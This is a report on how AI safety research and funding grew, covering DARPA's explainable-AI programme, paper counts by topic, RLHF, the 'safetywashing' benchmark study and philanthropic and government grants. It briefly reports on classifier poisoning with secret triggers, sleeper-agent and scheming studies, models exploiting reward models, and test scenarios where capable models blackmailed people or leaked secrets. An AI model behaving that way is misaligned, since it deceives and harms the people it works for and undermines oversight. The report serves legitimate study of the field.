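| 2019 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 96.9 | 38% |
| 2020 (requested) | 26.1 | 25.6 | 161.2 | 32% |

XAI's budget through 2020 totals about $73 million, excluding the programme's final year and assuming Congress granted the full request for 2020. Between 2018 and 2020, the two programmes' combined budget rose by more than half, but their share of the budget line fell from almost a half to a third because DARPA was adding other AI programmes faster. The line doesn't cover all of DARPA's AI spending, so the falling share is weak evidence about the agency as a whole, but it is still a clear example of safety-related funding growing while its share shrinks.

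### How the teams tested explanations

Gunning and Aha argued that no automatic score could replace experiments on people, because an explanation is only effective if it helps someone. The Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the programme, gave the teams a template for the first round of experiments. Participants did a task, such as deciding which of a system's recommendations to follow, under one of four conditions:

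- using the new system without its explanations
- using it with an explanation for every decision
- using it with only part of each explanation
- using a leading conventional system that could not explain itself.

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing the first with the last shows how much accuracy, if any, the developers gave up to make the system explainable. The teams could measure how satisfied users were, how well users performed the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. The teams could also test users' mental models of the system, for example by having users predict what it would do next.

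The original plan gave all teams the same test problems in the second phase, which would have allowed a direct comparison of their methods. By 2019, Gunning and Aha were describing problems that the developers and the evaluator would both help select, and results from different tasks are harder to compare.

Matt Turek, who led the programme in its later years, summarised its results in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 briefing. About 12,700 people had taken part in its studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases. But they improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the mental effort of reading them could make performance worse.

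The preference for explanations is weak evidence of safety, since people can like an explanation that is false. The benefit when the AI is wrong matters much more, because that is when a user needs to step in. Turek's briefing gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the benefit was large enough to justify the extra effort.

Some results also cast doubt on the trade-off between explanation and accuracy that had shaped the programme. A Berkeley team used an explanation technique to check whether an image classifier was using the same kind of evidence as in training. When they used the check to correct the classifier's first guesses, accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 on aircraft. These are small gains on one type of task, but they show that explanation doesn't always reduce accuracy. The work is also another example of research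 that serves both safety and capabilities.

The most direct contribution to safety in Turek's briefing came from Carnegie Mellon. An attacker can "poison" a classifier during training so that it makes a mistake whenever a secret pattern appears in an image. A person using the team's tool was better at identifying poisoned classifiers than the automated systems available in September 2020. The team also found that triggering the mistake didn't require the exact pattern, so people other than the original attacker could exploit it.

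DARPA planned from the start for the programme to last four years, so its end in 2021 is not a sign of waning interest. Its software remained available through XAITK. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports that in 2026 DARPA invited proposals for CLARA, a programme that combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning. Granted AI, a website about grants, quotes DARPA's requirement of "strong explainability to humans", based on logical proofs, and puts awards at up to $2 million per team, roughly what the best-funded XAI teams received each year. CLARA's approach is closer to MYCIN's than to LIME's, since the proof would be part of how the system reached its answer.

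### Counts of papers on explanation

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model. Of these, 5 were published in 2014 and 3 in 2015. The number rose steadily from 2016, and especially sharply in 2018.

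The remaining five years average about 71 papers a year, roughly 18 times as many as in 2014 and 2015. The twelve conferences together grew much more slowly, so the share of their papers on explanation must have risen, unless the search missed most of the early work.

The search certainly missed some early papers. Zeiler and Fergus's "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" has none of the search terms in its title, and neither does the Oxford paper, whose title mentions "saliency maps". The LIME paper's full title does contain "Explaining". Researchers seem to have adopted the searchable words as the subject became popular, which makes growth look faster than it was. But even if the search missed three-quarters of the early papers and none of the later ones, output would have more than quadrupled.

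*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers a wider range of fields, including medicine, law and psychology as well as computer science. Jacovi started with 3,101 papers that matched at least two keywords, such as "interpretability" and "feature importance". In a random sample of 100, 99 were about XAI. He then added papers from published reading lists and followed citations in both directions. After removing 25 mistakes, he had 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022. The number generally grew from year to year, mostly because of computer science, and papers in medicine grew exponentially. The collection favours influential papers and those that use current terms, so it probably also undercounts early work.

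Adadi and Berrada reported in a 2018 survey that the growth was exponential. Nauta and colleagues did not find exponential growth in their full set of papers, though they did at two conferences, ICML and ACL. Either result rules out a decline after 2016.

None of these studies provides a baseline from before the boom. Nauta and colleagues start in 2014, Jacovi's growth chart omits papers from before 2013, and Adadi and Berrada's claim is about the later rise. Toner and Acharya chart interpretability clusters from 2010, but they found those clusters by searching for topics that were popular around 2020. Jacovi has published his data, so anyone could count the older papers in it, though his keywords would match few papers about rule traces.

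### Decline, pause or change

Research on explaining expert systems declined mainly because people stopped building those systems, and most of the decline came before deep learning. Explanation research may have paused in the first years of the boom. Eight papers in two years at twelve conferences is very few, even allowing for missed titles, and researchers may well have focused more on improving networks than on understanding them. But there may have been just as little of this research in the years before 2012. After 2016, there was almost certainly more explanation research than at any earlier time.

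DARPA's money can't have started the recovery, since the increase began in 2016 and the teams began work in May 2017. The call for proposals may have drawn people to the subject a little earlier. The European Union's data protection law, adopted in April 2016, may have done so too, because it set off a debate about whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

The larger change was in what researchers were explaining. Work on MYCIN dealt with how a program could present rules that people had written. LIME approximated the behaviour of models without hand-written rules, and Zeiler and Fergus studied what the parts of such a model responded to. Deep learning made explanation harder, and that difficulty attracted researchers. More recently, interpretability has become a large part of narrow safety research, with language models as a main subject.

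### Whether explanations make systems safer

Critics doubt that this research has made AI much safer. One objection is that an explanation can look right and still misdescribe the model. This can happen with a saliency map, though it couldn't with MYCIN's trace. Nauta and colleagues recount work by Julius Adebayo and co-authors, who showed that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any information about the network. A viewer who sees the outline of a dog assumes that the network recognised the dog by its shape.

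Adebayo and his co-authors also proposed a partial remedy of scrambling the network's parameters and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it wasn't showing what the network had learned. If it does change, it might still be wrong, so passing the test doesn't prove that a method is good. Other checks use artificial data for which researchers know in advance what a model should rely on.

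Many researchers didn't run such checks. Of the 312 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that introduced a new method, 33 percent offered only examples that looked convincing. Another 22 percent included a study with users, and about a quarter of those, roughly 16 papers, used experts in the relevant field. When researchers did measure quality, they often measured whether an explanation agreed with what people already believed, a test that a plausible but false explanation would pass.

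Testing improved from 2016 to 2020, as the fraction of papers with quantitative tests rose slightly and the fraction with only examples fell, but the fraction with user studies stayed at around 20 percent. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* reports that this problem persists. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports that a comprehensive synthesis of the existing user studies was still missing.

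User studies also have problems. People tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so a method that faithfully reported a network's strange reasoning could score badly. One common test measures whether users can predict what an AI will do. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in a study with 69 participants, warn that the traditional way of scoring this test can give misleading results.

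A second objection is that even popular methods don't help people make decisions. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes two projects with experts, one on online shopping fraud and one on matching papers to peer reviewers. The researchers concluded that general-purpose XAI methods did not improve people's performance on the real tasks that had motivated those methods. The DARPA results were more hopeful, perhaps partly because the teams chose many of their own test problems. Turek reported that explanations improve performance only on tasks that are difficult enough.

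Some critics would stop trying to explain opaque models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly. This avoids the risk of a false explanation, and DARPA also funded work of this kind. The approach works well for tables of medical or criminal records, where simple models often do about as well as complex ones, but it is much less practical for images and language. Lipton also pointed out that a readable type of model stops being readable once it gets big enough. A decision tree with 10,000 branches, for example, would be too large for a person to follow.

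The evidence that explanations improve safety is stronger when developers and auditors use them to look for faults before a system goes into use, as with the snow behind the wolves and the poisoned classifiers. The explanations don't have to be completely accurate, because a developer can test any suspicion they raise by changing the input and seeing what the model does. A drone operator in the middle of a mission usually can't run such tests and has to decide whether to believe the explanation. DARPA designed its programme mainly for people like the operator, for whom the evidence of a benefit is weaker.

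## What kind of safety research grew

Most of the new narrow safety papers are about interpretability, attacks on language models and defences against them, or alignment training. Few directly address deception or dangerous capabilities. Alignment training, the topic hardest to separate from product development, makes up about a fifth of the total. Leaving it out would lower safety's share of 2026 conference papers from 8.3 percent to about 6.7 percent, so it doesn't account for the surge.

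### Topics in the two conference datasets

The conference tracker and Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* both assign each safety paper one main topic, and their topic lists mostly match. More than 90% of the papers in each dataset date from 2023 or later, so the topic totals are in effect a breakdown of the growth since ChatGPT's release.

| Topic | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
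|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming (searching for ways to make a model misbehave) | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards (such as filters on a model's answers) | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
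| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of idealised decision-makers) | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| Control (limiting the harm a disobedient model could do) | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Biological risk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (0.05%) |
| Other | 139 (6%) | 172 (8%) |

The datasets divide red-teaming from robustness differently, but the two topics together make up 25 percent of each.

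Silva and Oduro also find that interpretability and the closely related topic of monitoring fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, while the shares for attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations grew. The 2020 percentages are rough because they describe only 34 papers. The number of interpretability and monitoring papers still rose from 19 to about 417, and their share of all papers accepted by the conferences rose from 0.3 to 2.1 percent.

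Agent foundations, an old branch of safety research that was always small, stagnated during the boom, which is the closest any branch came to a decline. It had 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, while its share of safety papers fell from 18 percent to less than 1. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered the subject, gave up technical research for communications and policy in 2024, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field built from a table of 323 dated events.

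The same history has yearly keyword counts of preprints, which show when each topic took off.

| Year | All safety preprints | Interpretability | Training on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 25 |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 43 |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 275 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 1,777 |

From 2022 to 2025, interpretability grew about eightfold, slightly less than safety as a whole, and preference training grew 41-fold. The preference training column may include papers that the safety total leaves out. But even if the total included every preference training paper, removing them would leave 384 safety preprints in 2022 and 2,036 in 2025, a fivefold rise.

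### Deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk

Control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk account for 28 of Silva and Oduro's safety papers (1.3 percent) and 101 of the tracker's (4.3 percent). Part of the difference is timing, since 43 percent of the tracker's safety papers are from 2026, which their dataset doesn't cover. But timing is unlikely to explain all of it. If the tracker's safety papers up to 2025 had matched Silva and Oduro's rate, only about 17 would be on these topics. The other 84 would have to be from 2026 and make up 8 percent of that year's safety papers, about six times the earlier rate.

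Differences between the topic lists probably explain much of the rest. The largest gap is in tests for dangerous capabilities, with 55 papers against 11. Silva and Oduro have separate topics for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and for audits (13). The tracker has neither, so a paper that tests a model for several kinds of harm could easily fall under different topics in the two lists.

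Both datasets also miss some of this work. Silva and Oduro left out the separate NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, where new safety tests often appear. The tracker evidently did too, because its total for 2023 matches theirs exactly. Some of the best-known studies of deception, such as Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" and Apollo Research's "In-Context Scheming", first came out as reports from the organisations themselves.

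Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks the field cites in public to justify its work are almost absent from its peer-reviewed papers. That fairly describes the papers' main topics, but it understates how many have some bearing on those risks. For example, a method for reading a model's internal state would be classified as interpretability, even though it might one day expose a deceptive model.

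Their figures on evidence are harder to dispute. About 94 percent of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, around 1 percent study people, and 0.8 percent use evidence from deployed systems, so the research that grew consists overwhelmingly of experiments on models. Only 11 percent of the abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, about the same share as in 2020–2022.

### How human feedback trains a model

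Before alignment training, a language model only continues text. Asked a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the standard remedy in "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their version of reinforcement learning from human feedback has four steps:

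1. People write good answers to a sample of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and people rank the answers from best to worst.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. If answers A and B score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance.
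4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model only approximates human judgement, and the first model can learn to exploit its mistakes. The last step therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the first model's behaviour after step 1. Training maximises the reward model's score minus β × ln(p/q), where p is the probability that the first model now gives the answer, q is that probability after step 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times more likely loses about 0.3 points.

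This counts as alignment because the goal comes from people's judgements, and many goals are hard to write as a formula. In an early demonstration in 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person repeatedly choose the better of two short clips.

But nothing in the procedure is specific to safety. The people ranking answers can reward tidy code as well as a refusal to help with a bomb. Ouyang and his co-authors improved both usefulness and safety. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, a large gain for a product. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on one test and produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but it was not significantly less biased.

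Companies now use preference training routinely, which is why *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes it as having succeeded and then become part of ordinary machine learning. The language models that sorted the conference papers probably allowed for this by putting most work on preference training under general capabilities. The 1,777 preprints on preference training in 2025 equal 47 percent of that year's safety total, but alignment training makes up only 18 to 20 percent of the conference safety papers.

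### The 2026 share without alignment training

The tracker's topic totals combine all years, so the 2026 safety share without alignment training is an estimate. If alignment training made up 19.6 percent of safety papers in 2026, as it did across all years, it accounted for about 196 of that year's 999 safety papers. That leaves about 803 of 11,979 accepted papers, or 6.7 percent.

Even if all 457 alignment-training papers had appeared in 2026, that year would still have 542 other safety papers, or 4.5 percent of the total. That is three times safety's entire share in 2023, including alignment training. Excluding alignment training in the same way would lower Silva and Oduro's 2025 share from 6.4 percent to no less than 4.4 percent.

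Excluding the topic altogether is probably too strict, since some of these papers deal with harmful requests or with models that exploit their reward. The true figure for safety, if there is one, lies between the two shares.

### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

People have long argued about whether training on preferences should count as safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out both sides. Supporters say that a powerful system might follow a request literally with disastrous results, as in the story of King Midas, and that a model could remain capable in a new situation but pursue the wrong goals. Opponents reply that people prefer smarter assistants, so training on preferences mostly rewards competence, and that the preferences companies use are often about tasks such as summarising and writing code.

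Ren and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, call the arguments on both sides dubious and propose a measurement instead. If a safety benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order as capability tests, developers can raise their safety scores just by building more capable models. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

The researchers first gave each model a capability score, using 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is a weighted sum of the standardised results, and they used principal component analysis to choose the weights that spread the models' scores out as much as possible. For the 26 chat models, this single score captured 71 percent of the variation across the 12 tests.

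They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark. This measure compares rankings and runs from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

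| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Robustness to fixed sets of tricky questions | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
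| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

A higher score means a safer model on every benchmark, so a negative figure means more capable models did worse. Scores on about half the benchmarks tracked capability closely. The WMDP result is almost true by definition, since models score higher on that benchmark when they know less about dangerous subjects. The sycophancy result is more informative, because nothing in the test required more capable models to flatter their users more.

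How closely a safety score tracks accuracy can depend as much on the metric as on the subject. Calibration, for example, means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24, because it also rewards being right. Among chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a purer measure of calibration error.

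These results apply only loosely to the growth in safety papers. Alignment training and scalable oversight, where scores on the usual benchmarks correlate with capability, make up 27 percent of the tracker's safety papers. Robustness, red-teaming and safeguards make up 34 percent, and the jailbreak results suggest that much of this work concerns a kind of safety that greater capability doesn't provide. Ren and colleagues did not test interpretability, the largest topic, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

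Using a benchmark that correlates with capabilities also doesn't make a paper capabilities research. A researcher can hold the model fixed, change only the safety method, and use the benchmark to detect a real improvement. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this practice but think researchers abandon it too easily once a benchmark becomes popular.

They say safetywashing happens because work by known safety researchers gets the safety label by default, companies want to look responsible, and applicants describe capabilities work as safety to please funders. This is a further reason for caution about the counts, since both the tracker and Silva and Oduro classified papers from titles and abstracts, where such framing would appear.

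### Objections and later evidence

Adam Khoja, Ren and colleagues (2024) posted a summary online, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, which drew good objections from readers. They pointed out that the correlations describe a particular set of models, not the benchmarks themselves, so a researcher could change the result by choosing different models. Newer models also tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together without either causing the other. Khoja agreed that the correlations don't show a causal or permanent link, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that bigger models won't solve.

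The other objection was that correlation ignores the size of the improvement. If more capable models always score higher on a benchmark, but only slightly, nobody can claim much progress by making a model bigger. Khoja largely accepted this too.

In a related study, the results depended heavily on the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for agents. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell records of dangerous behaviour from harmless ones. The correlation between general knowledge and correctly clearing the harmless records was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for 20.

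There is apparently no direct replication of Ren and colleagues' work on newer models, but several later results bear on parts of it:

- Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks among 21 models (0.08) and a modest positive one among 41 (0.34). Ren and colleagues had found negative ones.
- In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail people or leak secrets, more capable models behaved worse (−0.44 among 21 models). The link was much weaker among 40 (−0.16), and the difference could be chance.
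- *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models will use dangerous capabilities when given the chance, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. The measure of capability was LMArena, the new name for the Chatbot Arena that Ren and colleagues had examined as an alignment benchmark.
- *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, notes early evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

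The exact correlations in the 2024 study are therefore out of date, but its broader finding still holds. More capable models do not reliably behave better when they are attacked or have an incentive to misbehave, which supports Bengio and colleagues' view that some safety problems need dedicated work.

But a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. On R-Judge's main metric, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues scored. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 79 percent reduce safety to pass or fail, without accounting for how bad a failure would be.

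### Who wrote the new papers

Papers linked to established safety organisations and their funders made up only a small part of the growth. The tracker's creators searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for a list of such organisations, fellowships and funders, and a language model checked the matches. They found a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. The number of linked papers grew thirtyfold, but their share fell from 56 to 16 percent because the number of papers without a link rose from 4 to 804.

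Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but the decline doesn't depend on them. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers from all years had a link, including a third of those from before 2026 (around 450 of 1,350).

The search's creators estimate that it missed about 10 percent of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 percent. The list of organisations also goes out of date as new ones form, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records 24 new ones in 2024 alone. On the other hand, the list includes general AI companies and Mila, a large academic institute in Quebec, so papers from dedicated safety organisations make up an even smaller share of the total. MATS, a fellowship programme that trains safety researchers, led 48 papers over the whole period, more than any other organisation on the list.

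The researchers who took up safety because of language models therefore seem to have come mostly from universities and elsewhere in mainstream machine learning. This raises the question of whether their papers are as useful for safety as the earlier ones.

*I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* describes a third database, of nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator, a former trader who had been studying the field for about a month, thinks most of the papers are not substantive because academics write them to build careers rather than to reduce the danger from AI. This is an impression, and no measurement of quality supports it.

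Silva and Oduro's ratings suggest the opposite. Among the papers that their lenient first stage classed as safety, about a quarter of those from 2020 treated safety as more than a side note, compared with about four-fifths of those from 2025. Recent papers are much more likely to present safety as a main goal, though abstracts can't show whether the research itself became more relevant or researchers just learned to describe it that way.

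## Funding for safety and for AI as a whole

Funding for narrow safety has grown faster than investment in AI since 2014, but it started very low. Traceable funding rose from under $2 million in 2014 to about half a billion dollars in grants in 2025. That year, investors put more than a thousand dollars into AI companies for every dollar that philanthropists gave to safety. Funding for broad safety is harder to trace and may have grown slightly more slowly than investment. These totals include little or none of what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which is probably the largest part of safety funding.

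### Spending from 2014 to 2017

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) contains the earliest estimate. Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, plus a rough figure for researchers at companies. The total was $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Almost all of the 2014 money went to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had safety programmes.

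This strict version of narrow safety leaves out mainstream computer science on subjects such as verification and transparency, because Farquhar found that work too hard to assess. DARPA's explainable AI programme alone had a budget of $11.1 million in fiscal year 2017, more than his forecast for the whole field.

Some of the growth in funding went to higher salaries rather than more research. Farquhar assumed that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, and warned that a researcher who moved from a poorly funded nonprofit to OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much. Several leading researchers moved from nonprofits and universities to OpenAI or Google DeepMind around that time.

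Farquhar tried to count money when it was spent, not when a funder announced it. The difference matters for the Future of Life Institute's grants. Elon Musk had pledged $10 million for a research programme, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation, added $1,186,000. In July 2015 the institute picked 37 teams from almost 300 applications and planned to give them about $7 million over three years (Tegmark 2015, *And the winners are…*). Farquhar assumed that the teams spent nothing in 2015, 37 percent of the money in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later.

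On that schedule, the grants account for about $2.6 million of the 2016 total. If he had counted the whole $7 million in 2015, the field's funding would have appeared to fall from $10.3 million that year to $4.0 million in 2016, even though spending doubled.

### Grants from 2017 to 2023

After 2017, the record of safety funding depends mainly on Open Philanthropy, which gives away money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

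In *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, McAleese (2023) used the main funders' grant databases to estimate how much money went to research on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had given about $307 million since 2017, including $73 million in 2022. Three smaller funds gave about $44 million in 2022, bringing that year's total to roughly $117 million. McAleese also quotes estimates of $40 million for 2019, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and $10 million to $50 million for 2020, from the philosopher Toby Ord.

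These figures don't continue Farquhar's series exactly. They record grants when a funder makes them, so a five-year, $11 million grant to a Berkeley research centre counts entirely in 2021. They also leave out spending by companies, which McAleese estimated separately.

The 2022 total is less certain than the others because about $32 million of it came from the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February and closed in November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Many recipients had to return money they had received after 11 August. McAleese counted only grants made before August, but he warns that some of that money may never have reached the recipients. Without the FTX grants, the 2022 total is $85 million.

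### Commitments in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving has since increased its grantmaking very quickly. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

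The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, gives figures for other philanthropic funders. The table combines the bulletin's main entries with Coefficient's own figures.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | The first half of the year, doubled |
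| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Midpoint of its announced range |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | A guess |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | The first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A guess from its plans for all causes |

The 2025 column totals $492 million, 71 percent of it from Coefficient. The 2026 column totals nearly $1.8 billion, but a third of that is the bulletin's extrapolation for Longview and its guess for the OpenAI Foundation.

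Both totals probably count some money twice, because these funders also give to one another's projects. They also include money for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 89 recipients by what their websites describe and puts 86 percent of the money under AI. The bulletin's figure of $400 million for Coefficient in 2025 apparently includes grants from two funds with wider aims.

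Spending on safety in 2026 will probably be far below the amount that funders commit that year, because much of the money will pay for work in later years. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the industry. Spread evenly, those two grants come to about $58 million a year, less than half their total. Coefficient's largest safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation that aims to employ 40 to 80 people. Resolution will probably take several years to spend that much, unless it buys a great deal of computing power.

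The next increase in safety funding may depend on the AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. The projection covers giving to all causes, and Berger didn't present it as a commitment. Stan points out that relying on this money would tie independent scrutiny of AI companies to their market value. A fall in AI shares could then cut both safety funding and AI investment, leaving the ratio between them much the same.

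Coefficient Giving has become somewhat less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before, though the total covers all its causes.

### Government programmes

Public funding for narrow safety is much smaller than philanthropic funding, at least where governments publish figures. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million in safety grants for 2023 and 2024, $5 million of which came from Open Philanthropy. According to McAleese, the $10 million a year was about 1 percent of the NSF's computer science budget. He thought the programme would cover robustness, the detection of unusual inputs, and interpretability, so some of the money may have gone to broad safety.

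The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a grant scheme called the Alignment Project. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) announced over £27 million (about $36 million) for some 60 projects in eight countries. This includes £5.6 million from OpenAI and contributions from Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and several other private funders. Only part of the £27 million is therefore public money, and adding the full amount to the funders' own totals would count some of it twice.

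The government also said that a second round would open that summer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The first round paid out, but any 2026 total that includes a second round is too high.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) allocated £59 million (about $79 million) over several years to a larger programme, Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to build an AI "guardian" that would check mathematically whether another system's actions were harmless. In November 2025, ARIA dropped the prototype because AI capabilities had advanced faster than expected, and turned to making verification tools that AI companies could use.

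These grants don't include what governments spend on their own researchers. The AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff. Stanford HAI also lists fully operational safety institutes in the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel, and newer or planned ones in at least six other countries. There is apparently no published total of their budgets.

Ordinary university funding is the biggest gap in the data on public funding, because governments that pay professors' salaries or doctoral students' stipends rarely record whether the research concerned safety. McAleese's estimates of the academic contribution that safety philanthropists didn't pay for run from $220,000 to $64 million a year, and he settled on $1 million. That figure seems far too low today, even for narrow safety. In the conference tracker, only 16 percent of the narrow safety papers from 2026 had a visible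 link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, so other sources must have paid for most of the rest.

A broader definition of safety funding could include much larger sums. In 2022, for example, Britain's main research funder announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI. Its priorities included "responsible and trustworthy AI" as well as health, agriculture and defence, so only part of the money should count as safety funding.

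### Announcements by OpenAI

OpenAI has made several large announcements that sound like safety funding. The smallest, a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, is the most clearly for safety research. OpenAI announced it in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and it is the same money as the £5.6 million in the British announcement.

The largest figure is the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has pledged for curing diseases and "AI resilience". According to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in four areas: life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. AI resilience covers children's use of AI, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. If the foundation split the money equally at each level, model safety would get about $83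 million, a third of the bulletin's guess, but the real split could be very different. The foundation has already put more than $125 million into health data, according to Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026).

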